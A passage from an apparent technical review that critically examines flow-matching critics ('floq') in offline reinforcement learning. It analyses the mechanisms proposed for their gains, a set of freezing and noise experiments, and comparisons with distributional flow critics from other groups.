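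A trainable last layer can do more than the flow-matching critic in the two-step example. With u₁ and u₂ frozen, it could weight them by 0.5 and 1 to reach (1, 2). The flow-matching critic cannot reach it, because its last coefficient is fixed at 0.5 and its second weight therefore stays at 1. The limit is similar with more steps. Seven useful gains can move w in at most seven directions, while the humanoid's action alone has 21 numbers. A new target outside these directions requires new features, in this or any other model.

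In the March study's freezing experiments, both critics keep their last two layers trainable. The monolithic critic can still reweight features, so Theorem 6.1 alone cannot explain a difference between the two.

### Supervision or capacity

Agrawalla and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that the distinction comes from the dense supervision that flow matching provides, not from what the networks can represent, since both compute linear functions of the input.

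*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) offers terms for this distinction. A network's approximation gap is the error that remains because it cannot express the right function. Its plasticity gap is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest it could achieve. While all parameters are trainable, the two linear critics have the same approximation gap, so any difference between them must be in plasticity, as Agrawalla's team maintains. But once the features are frozen, the monolithic critic can express only one function while the flow-matching critic can express a whole family, so the theorem compares their capacities.

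Reweighting doesn't need dense supervision either. Suppose the same two-step critic, with the same gains, trains only on its final error, always starting from 0. For the target (−2, 1), step-by-step training moved the second gain the wrong way, but gradient descent on the final error would bring it to −6, which gives w = (−2, 1) exactly.

Dense supervision does make each step easier to train. Every step solves an ordinary linear regression, which has no bad local minima, and its training signal doesn't have to pass through the later steps. When the loss applies only to the final output, the gradient for an early feature is multiplied by all the later factors and vanishes if one of them is zero. Dense supervision therefore has an advantage in training long calculations, but Theorem 6.1 doesn't measure it, because the theorem includes neither learning speeds nor a bound on how well either critic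 tracks a moving target.

It is also unclear how much of the linear model applies to floq. Floq uses one network for all its steps and receives the current number as a histogram, so it has no separate gains to adjust while the features stay fixed. An update that changes the slope of the velocity may change the features too. But the slope in a nonlinear network can differ from state to state, which would allow much finer reweighting than one gain per step. Agrawalla and colleagues call the extension to nonlinear networks an important open problem.

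### Slow weights, fast integration

In their discussion, Agrawalla and colleagues describe learning in a flow-matching critic as two nested loops. The slow outer loop updates the network's weights during training. The fast inner loop is integration, which adapts a prediction within one calculation while the weights stay fixed. A monolithic critic has to fit each new target by changing a static mapping from inputs to values, whereas a flow-matching critic learns a reusable procedure for moving an estimate towards its target. They connect this with meta-learning, in which a system learns how to adapt.

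The theorem supports this picture less directly than it may seem to, because the gains are weights and reweighting therefore happens in the slow loop. Integration does not use the current TD target, so if the target moves from −50 to −60, the critic's output stays the same until an update changes the weights.

Gains can also be fast in the sense that they settle sooner than feature weights, because their input is much larger. In the linear model, if the components of p have variance 1 and the targets lie around −180, as in floq's humanoid mazes, a gain halfway along the path settles roughly 8,000 times as fast as a feature weight. Floq's histogram input removes this effect.

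Agrawalla and colleagues also draw an analogy with language models that reason step by step. Each state-action pair, with its current target, corresponds to a prompt, and each integration step corresponds to a step of reasoning. In both cases, more steps use more computation at test time, which helps only if the model has been trained to use the intermediate steps. In the 2025 paper, they had already compared the possible self-correction of curved flows to backtracking in language models.

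The comparison with reasoning models remains an analogy that neither the theorem nor the experiments with critics test. A reasoning model can consult the text it has already written and vary the length of its answer, whereas floq passes only a single number from one step to the next and has a number of steps fixed in training. In their ICML slides, Agrawalla and colleagues list two open questions. The first is what in a flow would correspond to a language model's ability to explore different lines of reasoning. The second arises because language models learn to reason differently under reinforcement learning than from supervised examples, while floq's integration steps have so far had only supervised training.

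## Experiments that disturb or freeze parts of the critic

In their lay summary on the ICML page, Agrawalla and colleagues say that computing a value in small corrections lets the critic recover from earlier mistakes and keeps it adaptable, because it does not forget useful information too quickly. The two theorems make this plausible under their assumptions, but neither proves that trained critics behave this way. The team therefore disturbed or froze parts of critics during offline training and compared the success rates of the resulting policies. They kept the settings from the 2025 experiments for both floq and FQL.

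### Early steps with outdated weights

An old copy of a critic is a convenient source of realistic errors, because its velocities point towards TD targets that are now out of date. The team saved a copy of floq's velocity network after 250,000 updates and continued training the original. They then ran the first part of the integration with the saved weights and the rest with the current ones. All three tasks use eight steps, so a stale share of 25 per cent means two outdated steps followed by six current ones. At 100 per cent, the saved copy does the whole calculation. The success rates, in per cent, were:

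| Task | 0% stale | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antsoccer | 45 | 50 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 98 | 43 | 63 | 62 | 39 |
| Two cubes | 72 | 84 | 82 | 58 | 64 |

The policy did no worse in antsoccer and with two cubes when up to half of the steps were outdated. Agrawalla and colleagues see this as evidence of test-time recovery, but they acknowledge that any outdated steps caused a large drop in performance in the humanoid maze.

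On the two favourable tasks, however, there was little to recover from, since even the fully outdated critic lowered success rates by only 10 points in antsoccer and 8 with two cubes. The March study gives no error bars, but in 2025 Agrawalla and colleagues found standard deviations of 10 and 15 points over three runs on these tasks. If the new averages also come from three runs each, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 8 points in antsoccer and 12 with two cubes. Neither the gains from outdated steps nor the losses with the fully outdated critic can be clearly distinguished from that noise.

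The humanoid maze is a better test because a fully outdated critic costs 59 points there. Suppose that every outdated velocity is wrong by the same amount. With a contraction rate of c = 0.5, the recursion behind Theorem D.4 then gives the following errors, as percentages of the error from a fully outdated calculation. The last row gives the measured loss of success on the same scale:

| | 25% stale | 50% | 75% | 100% |
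|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value error without correction | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Value error with c = 0.5 | 14 | 30 | 52 | 100 |
| Measured loss of success | 93 | 59 | 61 | 100 |

Success need not fall in proportion to the value error, since a small error can be enough to rank two actions wrongly. But that doesn't explain why two outdated steps did more harm than four or six. The difference could be chance variation between runs. Two outdated steps may also produce intermediate numbers that the current network was rarely trained on, which would make the later velocities wrong too.

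It is also unclear whether the experiment disturbed the TD targets. The team describes training as unchanged, which suggests that the mixed calculation supplied only the values from which the policy learned. If it also supplied the targets, the errors would have fed back into training, making the test much harsher.

Agrawalla and colleagues compare this with monolithic critics whose early layers were frozen, which did much worse. But freezing layers is a different intervention, because floq still runs a complete network at every step. The outdated step produces a usable velocity, and the later steps use the current network. A monolithic critic with frozen layers has only one network, and part of it can no longer learn.

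A closer comparison would blend the outputs of two complete monolithic critics, one saved earlier and one current. If floq's velocities did not depend on the current number x, running a quarter of the steps with old weights would give a weighted average of one quarter old value and three quarters new. An ordinary agent could compute the same average from its two critics. If its policy also performed well with that average, the results in antsoccer and with two cubes could be explained without any correction by later steps.

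### Noise in the training targets

In the second experiment, the team added noise during training. At every update, they drew a random number ε uniformly between −κ and κ and added it to the TD target for FQL and to the velocity target for floq. They set κ to 0, 4, 8 or 16. (This κ is unrelated to the one that sets floq's starting range.) As the noise grew, FQL's success rates fell much faster than floq's, including in the ant maze and antsoccer, where the two methods started at similar levels. On some tasks, floq's success rate did not fall at all.

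The noise ε has a mean of zero, so a critic that averaged over enough samples would be unaffected. At κ = 16, ε has a standard deviation of 9.2. One extra step to the goal changes a return by at most 1 in these two environments, so the noise is large compared with the differences the critic must learn. With a million recorded steps and batches of 256, each recorded step appears about 500 times in 2 million updates. Perfect averaging over those appearances would reduce the noise to about 0.4, but a critic cannot average over all of them because the TD target changes between updates.

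Whether the two critics faced the same difficulty depends on how the noise entered floq's training. In the earlier example, the starting number is −90.5, the TD target is −50.5 and t = 0.5. With ε = 8, if the team added ε only to the velocity, the network still trained at the correct intermediate point, −70.5, but towards a velocity of 48 instead of 40. If they added it to the TD target before constructing the line, the point also moved, to −66.5.

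With the clean intermediate point, the noise is unrelated to the network's inputs. Other draws at the same point give velocities below 40, and the network can average them. The correct TD target still contributes to the input xₜ. With the noisy point, the input carries information about the noise, so the network learns to follow the noise.

This difference is large enough to reverse the contraction. With a starting range 20 wide and a fixed TD target, the best straight-line fit to the noisy velocities at t = 0.5 has these slopes:

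| Size of the noise | Clean intermediate point | Noisy intermediate point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | −1.4 |
| 8 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 16 | −2 | +0.9 |

A positive slope pushes nearby paths apart. If the team used noisy intermediate points, contraction could hardly explain the robustness at size 16. If they used clean points, paths could still contract, but floq's inputs would also contain an uncorrupted target that FQL never received. Agrawalla and colleagues do not state which intermediate points they used, but they write that they added the noise to the velocity targets, which fits clean points better.

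In their ICML slides, Agrawalla and colleagues attribute the robustness to learned error correction, but averaging could also produce it. If overfitting to the noise makes each of the eight velocities wrong by an independent random amount, averaging them reduces the error by a factor of about 2.8, even if no step responds to an earlier error. floq also averages its TD targets over eight starting numbers, which may cancel more of the error. The team did not report how an ensemble of eight monolithic critics performed with the same noise, although they had trained such ensembles in 2025.

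Floq's policy is also protected from the noise because it learns from the distilled critic, whose training loss, according to the description of the experiment, contains no added noise. FQL's policy learns directly from the critic trained on noisy targets. Distilling FQL's critic in the same way would remove this difference and take little extra work.

### Feature norms under TD learning, SARSA and Monte Carlo regression

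The plasticity explanation is about the network's features, so the team also measured these while training with three kinds of target, recording the norms of the last two hidden layers' outputs after layer normalization.

The first was ordinary TD learning, in which the current policy picks the next action a′. The second was SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), which also uses the critic's own estimate for the next state but takes the next action from the recording. If the recorded robot turned left and the current policy would turn right, SARSA evaluates the left turn. Its targets move at first and then settle, because the recorded behaviour never changes. The third was Monte Carlo regression, in which the critic fits the discounted sum of rewards that followed in the recording, so its targets are fixed from the start.

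In both floq and FQL, the last hidden layer adapted to the growing size of the values. But with TD learning, the norm of the layer before it fell rapidly in floq and not in FQL. (Agrawalla and colleagues say in one summary that FQL's norm rose, while their figure captions describe a slower fall.) With SARSA or Monte Carlo targets, floq's norms changed in a similar way to FQL's.

The team concludes that floq's final layers and integration handle the scale of the values, so earlier layers don't have to learn features just to track changes in scale. This fits the account of plasticity loss in which growing norms are a warning sign. The same architecture behaved differently with steadier targets, which is evidence that the effect doesn't come from the architecture alone.

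But TD learning and SARSA differ in more than how much their targets move. In TD learning, the critic also evaluates actions absent from the data and learns the value of a better policy, so the values differ too. Training floq on the actions of a fixed, already trained policy would keep the unfamiliar actions while allowing the targets to settle. If the norms still fell, unfamiliar actions or the level of the values would be a more likely cause than continuing target movement.

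A change in a norm measured after layer normalization mainly reflects the layer's learned factors and offsets. The normalization first gives the layer's outputs a fixed spread, which for 512 units corresponds to a norm of about 22.6, and the learned factors and offsets then rescale and shift them. The next layer can undo a change of scale, since halving all the features and doubling the weights applied to them leaves the result the same. A low norm by itself doesn't make a feature more useful or easier to adapt.

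The norm also does not measure how much the features change during training. According to the study, a flow-matching critic can track new targets while leaving its early features largely intact. A rapid fall in the norm of these features is a change, though it could be a harmless one of scale. Comparing the directions of the same state's features at 500,000 and 2 million updates would test the claim more directly. Agrawalla and colleagues also write that floq learns more isotropic features, meaning ones spread more evenly over different directions, but they measure only the features' norms.

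### Freezing all but the last two layers

To test more directly whether old features remain useful, the team trained the critic for 500,000 updates, then froze all but its last two layers and continued offline TD learning. They compared each frozen run with a normal one on four tasks.

FQL's success rate fell to near zero on almost all tasks and hardly recovered. Floq returned to about the level of its normal run on three tasks and remained competitive on the fourth. This experiment produced the largest contrast between the two kinds of critic of any offline experiment in the March study.

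In online learning, an agent can collect new data after part of its network is reset, and earlier researchers had found that it could recover. An offline agent can't collect new data, so its frozen features must support the later value functions with the data already available. Agrawalla and colleagues conclude that floq's features can do this and that FQL's can't.

The researchers also tried to rule out the network's structure as the cause. A ResNet critic, whose blocks resemble floq's steps, collapsed when they froze its features. So did a transformer critic, which received each state and action as four tokens and processed them jointly.

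Before freezing, the transformer reached 45 per cent in the large humanoid maze, compared with 14 for the plain FQL critic and 52 for floq in earlier tests. It reached 40 per cent in antsoccer. The team had also tried TQL, an existing transformer design with a regularizer, but it scored only 0 and 15 per cent on these tasks. A monolithic critic can therefore come close to floq in normal offline training on a hard task and still collapse after freezing. A critic evidently doesn't need to survive freezing to score well, and much of floq's ordinary advantage may have another source.

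FQL's collapse is more severe than one would expect from a loss of plasticity alone. If its last layers merely couldn't fit new targets, the policy might stop improving, but it would not have to lose what it had already learned. In the experiment with outdated weights, policies that used a completely outdated floq critic still succeeded 35 to 64 per cent of the time. FQL's fall to near zero means that continued training with frozen features made the policy worse. Runaway values could cause this, since TD learning can become unstable when the features do not suit the policy being evaluated. Plots of the value estimates after freezing would help distinguish this from an inability to fit new targets.

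After the freeze, floq's trainable last layers also have more features to work with than FQL's, even if no individual feature is more plastic. Floq's frozen layers receive the current number x and the time t as well as the state and action. Over eight steps, they therefore give the trainable layers eight different sets of features for the same state and action, while FQL's give one. As the targets move, the integration can also pass new values of x through the frozen layers.

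Floq's distilled critic may also have given it an advantage. The study describes freezing the critic's early layers but does not mention freezing this additional network. If the distilled critic remained fully trainable, floq's policy learned from a network that could adapt all its layers, while FQL's policy learned from one that could adapt only two. This matters because policy training depends on how the estimated value changes with the action, and in FQL that gradient passes through the frozen layers.

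The timing may also have favoured floq. Accurate values spread backwards from the goal over many updates, so a critic that learns more slowly will have been trained on accurate values for fewer states by update 500,000. Freezing each critic when its policy reaches a set success rate would be fairer than freezing both at the same update. Repeating the test at several points would also show whether FQL ever learns features that remain useful.

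Finally, the experiment tests whether old features are useful for new targets. It does not test the lay summary's claim about forgetting, because frozen layers cannot forget and the claim concerns a critic whose layers can all change. Testing that claim would require retraining an unfrozen critic on an old set of targets and measuring how quickly it fits them.

### A single step, and predicting the final target

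The team used two modified flow critics to test which parts of the training matter. The first was the single-step version from the 2025 comparison, trained only at t = 0. When Agrawalla and colleagues froze its early layers, it held up better than FQL but worse than full floq.

The single-step critic has no later steps to correct an error and no gains to reweight earlier features, so its lead over FQL must have another cause. The team suggested in 2025 that training on many starting numbers improves the features. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why those features would remain useful after a freeze. The distilled critic could account for part of the difference, since the single-step version presumably has one too.

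The remaining gap between one step and full floq is clearer evidence that something about the full procedure helps, because both versions have the same kinds of inputs and train a policy the same way. Agrawalla and colleagues credit integration, but full floq both trains at all times t and takes several steps. A critic could train at all times and still compute its values in one step. They included such one-step critics when they varied K in 2025, and found that floq beat FQL at every number of steps. But they did not report a frozen version of the one-step critics, so the freezing experiment can't separate richer training from repeated computation.

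The second modified critic kept the integration and the training at every step, but its network predicted the TD target y instead of the velocity y − z. The idea came from image generation, where other researchers had argued that networks should predict the clean image directly. In reinforcement learning, the change lowered floq's performance to about the level of a monolithic critic. The network learned to ignore the intermediate number, and its steps became a set of separate ordinary critics.

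The loss explains this outcome. For a given state and action, the correct answer y is the same at every intermediate point x, so a network that predicts y directly doesn't need x. To predict y − z, the network needs x to infer the path's starting point, z. With images, even direct prediction requires the noisy input, because it indicates which of many possible images is the right answer.

Dense supervision is therefore not enough by itself, because the critic received a training signal throughout the calculation and still behaved like an ordinary critic. Forcing the critic to use the random number seems to matter more, which is consistent with the single-step result and with the failure of floq's first version.

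Direct prediction also creates a problem for test-time recovery as an explanation of floq's gains. The usual way to turn a predicted endpoint ŷ into a velocity is to divide the remaining distance, ŷ − x, by the remaining time, 1 − t. If ŷ does not depend on x, this velocity has the same slope as the ideal field, whose last step removes every earlier error. The team does not say whether it used this conversion. If it did, the critic had ideal recovery from velocity errors but gained nothing over a monolithic one. Agrawalla and colleagues say that direct prediction eliminates both recovery and plasticity, but under this conversion it would eliminate only plasticity. The result would then favour better features as the source of the gains.

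The same experiment is a partial answer to the objection about the distilled critic. The team reports no change to that part of the method for the direct-prediction version. If that version also used a distilled critic, distillation can't be what raises floq above FQL in normal training. Distillation could still matter in the noise and freezing experiments, for which the team reports no direct-prediction results.

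### More steps than in training

According to Theorem D.4, increasing the number of steps K lowers the limit on the final error without any change to the weights. The team did not vary K in any of the disturbance experiments, so they don't test this. The relevant evidence is an ICML slide where Agrawalla and colleagues report that floq generalizes to new states and actions, and to targets and data that change during training, but not to longer integrations.

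The failure is somewhat surprising because floq trains its velocity field at random times between 0 and 1, not just at the times used in its eight steps, so smaller steps should follow the field more accurately. But the critic has always used eight-step values in its TD targets, and changing the step size changes the value that a curved path leads to.

Suppose a path starts at −90.5 and its velocity falls steadily from 80 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. A calculation with eight steps ends at −45.5, one with 16 steps at −48, and one with infinitely many steps at −50.5. Using more steps follows the field more accurately, but if training has adapted to eight-step values, the change can disturb the ranking of actions whose paths curve differently.

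Adding steps also makes the critic depend more on the end of the path, where floq's histogram input is nearly the same for neighbouring numbers. With a single target and a starting range of 20, the training points at the last step span 2.5 if there are eight steps, but only about 0.6 if there are 32.

The theorem and the slide do not strictly contradict each other, because the theorem compares a disturbed calculation with an undisturbed one with the same number of steps. Extra steps could bring the two results closer together while moving both away from the value that the critic learned to produce. The theorem therefore implies smaller errors but not better values, and for floq as currently trained, adding steps after training apparently doesn't improve the values.

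This limits a 2025 suggestion by Agrawalla and colleagues that one floq network contains a family of critics with different capacities, from which a user could choose after training. A smaller critic works only for computing the values that train the policy. A larger one needs its own training, and in the large humanoid maze 2 million updates took about 22 hours with 16 steps, compared with 14 hours with eight.

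## Results from other groups

Other groups have produced evidence on two parts of the March study's explanation. Some built flow-matching critics that learn the whole distribution of returns, and improved on the simple loss that never beat floq's loss in the controlled comparison. Others measured how many integration steps a trained flow policy needs.

### Distributional flow critics from 2025

At least four groups published such critics in 2025. All of them train a flow to carry random numbers to sampled returns.

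*FlowCritic* models the return from a state rather than a state-action pair. Its targets sum the observed rewards over several steps and then use a sample from the critic, and the starting noise is independent of that sample. The Distributional Flow Critic, from *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics*, also pairs returns with independent noise. EVOR, by Espinosa-Dice, Brantley and Sun, uses its learned return model to choose actions at test time.

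Value Flows, by Dong et al., combines two losses. One is the simple distributional loss from the March comparison. The other requires the velocity fields of neighbouring states to agree at every flow time:

v(r + γx′, t | s, a) ≈ v̄(x′, t | s′, a′).

Dong et al. use the fact that if the return from the next state is x′, the return from the current one is r + γx′. They also estimate how much returns vary in each state and use this to decide which recorded steps get more weight in training. They report an average improvement of 1.3 times over other methods on 37 state-based and 25 image-based tasks.

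In *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in the second loss. The relation between x′ and r + γx′ holds for finished returns, at t = 1, but the flow has to start from the same noise in every state. With r = −1 and γ = 0.99, the relation would turn a starting number of 0.5 into −0.505, so the current state's flow would start from shifted noise. Dong et al. found that this loss alone made the velocity field diverge, so they added the simple loss to stabilize it. In small test problems with known return distributions, Xu and colleagues found that giving the second loss more weight made the learned distributions less accurate. *Value Forcing* (2026) returns to the idea of consistency at every flow time, with separate flows for the returns from states and from state-action pairs.

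### Sorting noise and returns

In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom and colleagues find a fault in the simple loss itself, which pairs starting numbers and returns at random. They measure the harm with the Wasserstein distance. To compute it for two equally long lists of numbers, sort both lists, take the difference at each rank, average the squared differences and take the square root. For continuous distributions, quantiles take the place of ranks:

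W₂(μ, ν)² = ∫₀¹ (F_μ⁻¹(τ) − F_ν⁻¹(τ))² dτ,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the value below which a fraction τ of the distribution lies.

Suppose an action leads to returns of −62, −60, −42 and −40 with equal probability. A critic that always outputs −51 gets the average exactly right, but it is off from the four returns by 11, 9, 9 and 11, so its Wasserstein distance from the true distribution is √101, or about 10.

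This distance suits TD learning because, for a fixed policy, a distributional backup multiplies the largest distance from the true return distributions by at most γ. If training misses each new target distribution by at most ε, the distance after many rounds is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. This bound is useful only if training keeps ε small.

This example uses four starting numbers, −9, −6, −4 and −1. The table shows one random pairing of these numbers with the four returns, and the pairing after sorting both lists.

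| Start | Random endpoint | Velocity | Sorted endpoint | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | −42 | −33 | −62 | −53 |
| −6 | −40 | −34 | −60 | −54 |
| −4 | −60 | −56 | −42 | −38 |
| −1 | −62 | −61 | −40 | −39 |

Under random pairing, the start at −9 may be matched with any of the four returns in the next update. The best velocity the network can learn there is the average, −42, and a single step of length 1 from any start ends at −51, which is not one of the returns. After sorting, low starts are always matched with low returns, so the lines no longer cross and one step can take −9 to −62.

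Random pairing also makes the loss hard to interpret. At t = 0 in this example, the average squared error cannot fall below 101 even if the critic produces exactly the right distribution. Groom and colleagues say that such a loss does not control the Wasserstein distance. Their appendix clarifies that the part of the loss above its minimum does control the distance if the velocity field is smooth enough. However, nobody knows that minimum during training. Random pairing therefore gives the critic noisy targets but does not prevent it from learning the right distribution.

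FlowIQN, the critic that Groom and colleagues propose, sorts the starting numbers and sampled returns for each recorded step. This removes the unknown minimum, and they prove that

W₂² ≤ (e^(2L) − 1)/(2L) × loss,

where L is the velocity's Lipschitz constant. The factor is about 3 for L = 1 but about 2,200 for L = 5, so the guarantee is useful only for fairly flat velocity fields. Sorting also works less well when the environment is random, because each recorded step contains only one of the possible next states. The critic then underestimates the spread of returns.

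Groom and colleagues switched sorting on and off in the same network to isolate its effect. The critics learned from fresh samples of known return distributions rather than TD targets. In the last task, the correct action is the one with the better 90th-percentile return.

| Test | Sorted, 2 steps | Sorted, 32 steps | Random, 2 steps | Random, 32 steps | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks, distance W₂ | 0.73 | 0.65 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
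| Three peaks, distance W₂ | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.73 | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| Correct actions, % | 100 | 100 | 12 | 57 | 100 |

Sorting helps a flow learn a distribution, but IQN, which has no flow steps, was still more accurate. The same order appeared on an OGBench task where the team froze an FQL policy and compared several critics' predictions with the returns the policy earned. The typical distance was 12.2 for C51, 16.7 for IQN, 18.6 for FlowIQN and 54.2 for Value Flows. If flow-matching critics do well in control, it is probably not because they model the return distribution especially accurately.

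### FlowIQN and floq on the same tasks

Groom and colleagues also trained full agents on OGBench, using two ways to get a policy from the critic. One is the method from FQL and floq, including the distilled critic. In the other, an imitating flow policy proposes 8 or 16 actions and the agent takes the one with the highest average value. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Environment | FQL | floq | FlowIQN, FQL's policy training | FlowIQN, choice among proposals |
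|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 25 | 47 | 52 | 72 |
| Puzzle, 3×3 | 29 | 37 | 32 | 30 |
| Puzzle, 4×4 | 9 | 28 | 17 | 47 |
| Scene | 57 | 57 | 56 | 59 |
| Ant maze, giant | 27 | 51 | 22 | 25 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 16 | 28 | 17 | 19 |
| Antsoccer | 61 | 65 | 44 | 61 |
| **Average** | 32 | 45 | 34 | 45 |

When both critics use the same kind of policy training, floq averages about 10 points more than FlowIQN, mostly because of the ant maze and antsoccer. FlowIQN catches up when it uses the other policy method. That change alone adds 30 points on the 4×4 puzzle, so a comparison of critics means little unless both use the same policy method.

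The middle columns come closest to a fair comparison between floq and a distributional flow critic. FlowIQN uses floq's histogram input and range of starting noise, and the team tuned it in similar stages. However, the floq scores come from the 2025 paper, not new runs, and the two networks still differ.

One difference that may be important is that FlowIQN's network receives the quantile τ of the starting number as an extra input at every step. Since τ already determines the endpoint, the network can reach zero loss without using the current number x. Such a network would have no slope in x and could not correct earlier errors. In the March study, a flow critic that could ignore x performed no better than an ordinary one. If the same happened with FlowIQN, it would explain why its average is so close to FQL's when the two use the same policy training.

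### Sharing the starting noise

Xu and colleagues reduce the noise without sorting. Their method, Path-Coupled Bellman Flows, starts the next state's flow and the current state's line from the same random number x₀. If the next state's flow ends at x′, the velocity target becomes

(r + γx′ − x₀) + λ[v̄ − (x′ − x₀)].

The first part is the simple distributional target. In the brackets, v̄ is the velocity the target network predicts on the next state's line, and x′ − x₀ is that line's actual velocity. Their difference shows whether the sample was unusually high or low. For example, with x₀ = 0.5, x′ = −10, r = −1 and γ = 0.99, the simple target is −11.4. If the network predicts −9.5 instead of the actual −10.5, the sample was 1 lower than expected, and with λ = 0.9 the target rises to −10.5.

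This correction can introduce a bias, because it averages to zero for points on the next state's line, while the critic trains on points from the current state's line. Xu and colleagues show in a Gaussian example that shared noise makes the bias small when γ is close to 1. The best λ still varied widely, from 0.9 with two cubes to 0.2 in the scene tasks and 0 in an image-based teleport maze. At λ = 0, the method reduces to the simple loss with shared noise.

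Path-Coupled Bellman Flows was tested on 38 tasks, with floq included to find out whether any gain comes from the flow alone or from modelling the full distribution. It scored 70 per cent with two cubes, against 47 for floq. Both scored 58 per cent on the scene tasks, and the differences were small on the 4×4 puzzle (32 against 28 for floq) and with three cubes (6 against 8 for floq).

These results don't answer the question. All 15 floq scores that Xu and colleagues report on the two-cube, scene and puzzle tasks match, down to the standard deviations, the ones that Groom and colleagues took from the 2025 paper. The scores were therefore probably copied, although Xu and colleagues write that they implemented all the baselines. Their method also chooses among 16 proposed actions, while floq trains a one-step policy. FlowIQN gained 20 points on the two-cube tasks from a similar change.

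### Averaging over possible endpoints

Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching, by Li and colleagues, removes noise while still training on the distribution. For each recorded step, the method draws K possible returns, picks one at random and constructs an intermediate point on the line to that return. The same point could also lie on a line to one of the other returns, so the method calculates each return's probability given the point and averages the velocities, weighted by these probabilities.

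In an example with two possible returns, 0 and 2, the starting noise comes from a standard normal distribution and the intermediate point at t = 0.5 is 0.25. A line through that point to 0 must have started at 0.5, and a line to 2 must have started at −1.5. The first start is more likely, so the returns get weights of 73 and 27 per cent. The velocities towards them are −0.5 and 3.5, and the weighted average is 0.58. Near t = 0 all returns get nearly equal weight, and towards t = 1 the weight shifts to the returns closest to the point.

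Li and colleagues prove that this average keeps the expected velocity target the same and never increases its variance. In two small problems with known answers, the mean squared error of the training target fell by 79.7 per cent when K rose from 1 to 8. The trained critic's return distribution improved much less, with its distance from the true returns falling by about 13 per cent.

Across 50 OGBench control tasks, the method averaged 51.6 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for Value Flows. It won on 35 tasks, tied on 7 and lost on 8. With K = 8, it also trained slightly faster than Value Flows.

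The Value Flows scores may not be a reliable reference, though. When Groom and colleagues reran the released code on the five state-based environments in this comparison, Value Flows averaged 41 per cent instead of the 51 that Li and colleagues list, and IQN averaged 41 instead of 26. In the rerun, the flow-based distributional critic in Value Flows therefore had no advantage over IQN, which doesn't use a flow. A lead over the listed scores could partly reflect differences in code or tuning.

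Li and colleagues also continued training online for a million steps in four environments. Their method rose from 67.5 to 94.75 per cent, and Value Flows from 62.25 to 86.25. FQL, which has a monolithic critic, rose from 53.25 to 93.5, nearly matching the better of the two flow-matching methods and overtaking the other. This is a reason for caution about floq's lead in the March study, which ended after 200,000 online steps, although the agents in that study had no offline phase and made many more updates per step.

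### Does the distribution matter after all?

None of these papers compares its critic with floq under equal conditions. Li and colleagues leave floq out of their main table, and the other two rely largely or entirely on old floq scores. Still, the results may explain why the distributional version lost in March. It used one sample per target, as Li and colleagues' method does when K = 1. Raising K from 1 to 8 increased that method's success rate from 13.8 to 44 per cent on a two-cube task and from 17 to 51 per cent on a 4×4 puzzle.

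Li and colleagues also tried giving all eight returns equal weight. With many samples, this trains the flow to move every starting number towards the average return, as floq's loss does. The success rate was about 24 per cent on the cube task and 30 per cent on the puzzle. Equal weights beat a single sample, much as floq's loss did in two of the March mazes. The version that preserved the distribution beat both, which is the best evidence so far for the view that distributions help.

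Results in the image-based teleport maze, where returns depend on luck, support the same conclusion. FQL scored 5 per cent, Value Flows 13, Path-Coupled Bellman Flows 14 and the method of Li and colleagues 22. IQN scored 4, so learning a distribution is evidently not enough. There is no floq score, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from using a flow.

A defender of the March study can reply that equal weighting is a poor substitute for floq. In the earlier example with four returns, an intermediate point at t = 0.95 may lie near −62 because the program built it from that return. Equal weighting then requires a velocity of 220, because the point is 11 away from −51 with only 0.05 of the time left. Floq averages the returns before it draws the line, so its intermediate points fit the average and don't need such a jump. The advantage of the distributional loss may therefore come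 from cleaner velocity targets and have little to do with the spread of returns.

The accuracy results also support the March study. Value Flows had by far the least accurate return distributions in the test with a frozen policy, yet its agents did about as well as IQN's in the same paper. FlowIQN was much more accurate than Value Flows, but with FQL's policy training it had lower success rates on the two-cube and three-cube tasks and on both puzzles. Groom and colleagues conclude that accuracy under a fixed policy does not fully predict performance, and they say the March study's explanation is consistent with their results.

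One March conclusion still holds under the newer losses, since floq still beats FQL without learning the distribution. The broader claim that modelling the distribution can reduce performance now seems to apply only to single-sample targets. A direct test would keep floq's network and policy training and change only the order of averaging. One version would average eight returns and then compute the velocity toward that average, and the other would compute eight velocities and then average them using Li and colleagues' weights.

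### How many steps does a trained flow need?

In FlowIQN, two steps are almost enough to read values from a trained critic. On the OGBench task with the frozen policy, the typical distance from the true returns was 18.9 with two steps and 18.6 with eight, and more steps did not reduce it further. This fits the geometry, because the lines between sorted pairs do not cross, so the network can learn nearly straight paths. With random pairing, paths must bend towards one return or another, and 32 steps did clearly better than two.

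During training, Groom and colleagues used four or eight steps for their OGBench agents. They also tried "shortcut" critics, which receive the step size as an input and learn to make one large step give the same result as two small ones. Most of these did worse than the normal version. In the giant ant maze, average success fell from 22 or 25 per cent, depending on the policy method, to almost zero. With two cubes, one shortcut version raised success from 72 to 79 per cent. The shortcut adds a second loss as well as allowing fewer steps, so either could have caused the failures.

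Most other evidence about steps comes from policies that imitate recorded behaviour. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies with ordinary regression on 28 imitation benchmarks. They attribute the flow policies' advantage mainly to the combination of injecting noise during training and calculating the action in several supervised stages. Representing several different actions for one situation mattered little. This closely resembles the March study's account of critics, in which random starting numbers and dense supervision help but modelling the distribution does not.

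A policy supervised at many stages in training may not need to run them all once trained. In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) tested six trained robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, plus a smaller baseline. They ran each with its usual 4 to 10 steps and with a single step, without retraining. Of 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 showed equal performance to within 3 percentage points (or the equivalent for task chains). Several steps were better in four, one step was better in two, and seven were inconclusive. On a physical robot arm, 3 of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference, and one of those favoured the single step. The models ran 1.6 to 4.8 times as fast with one step.

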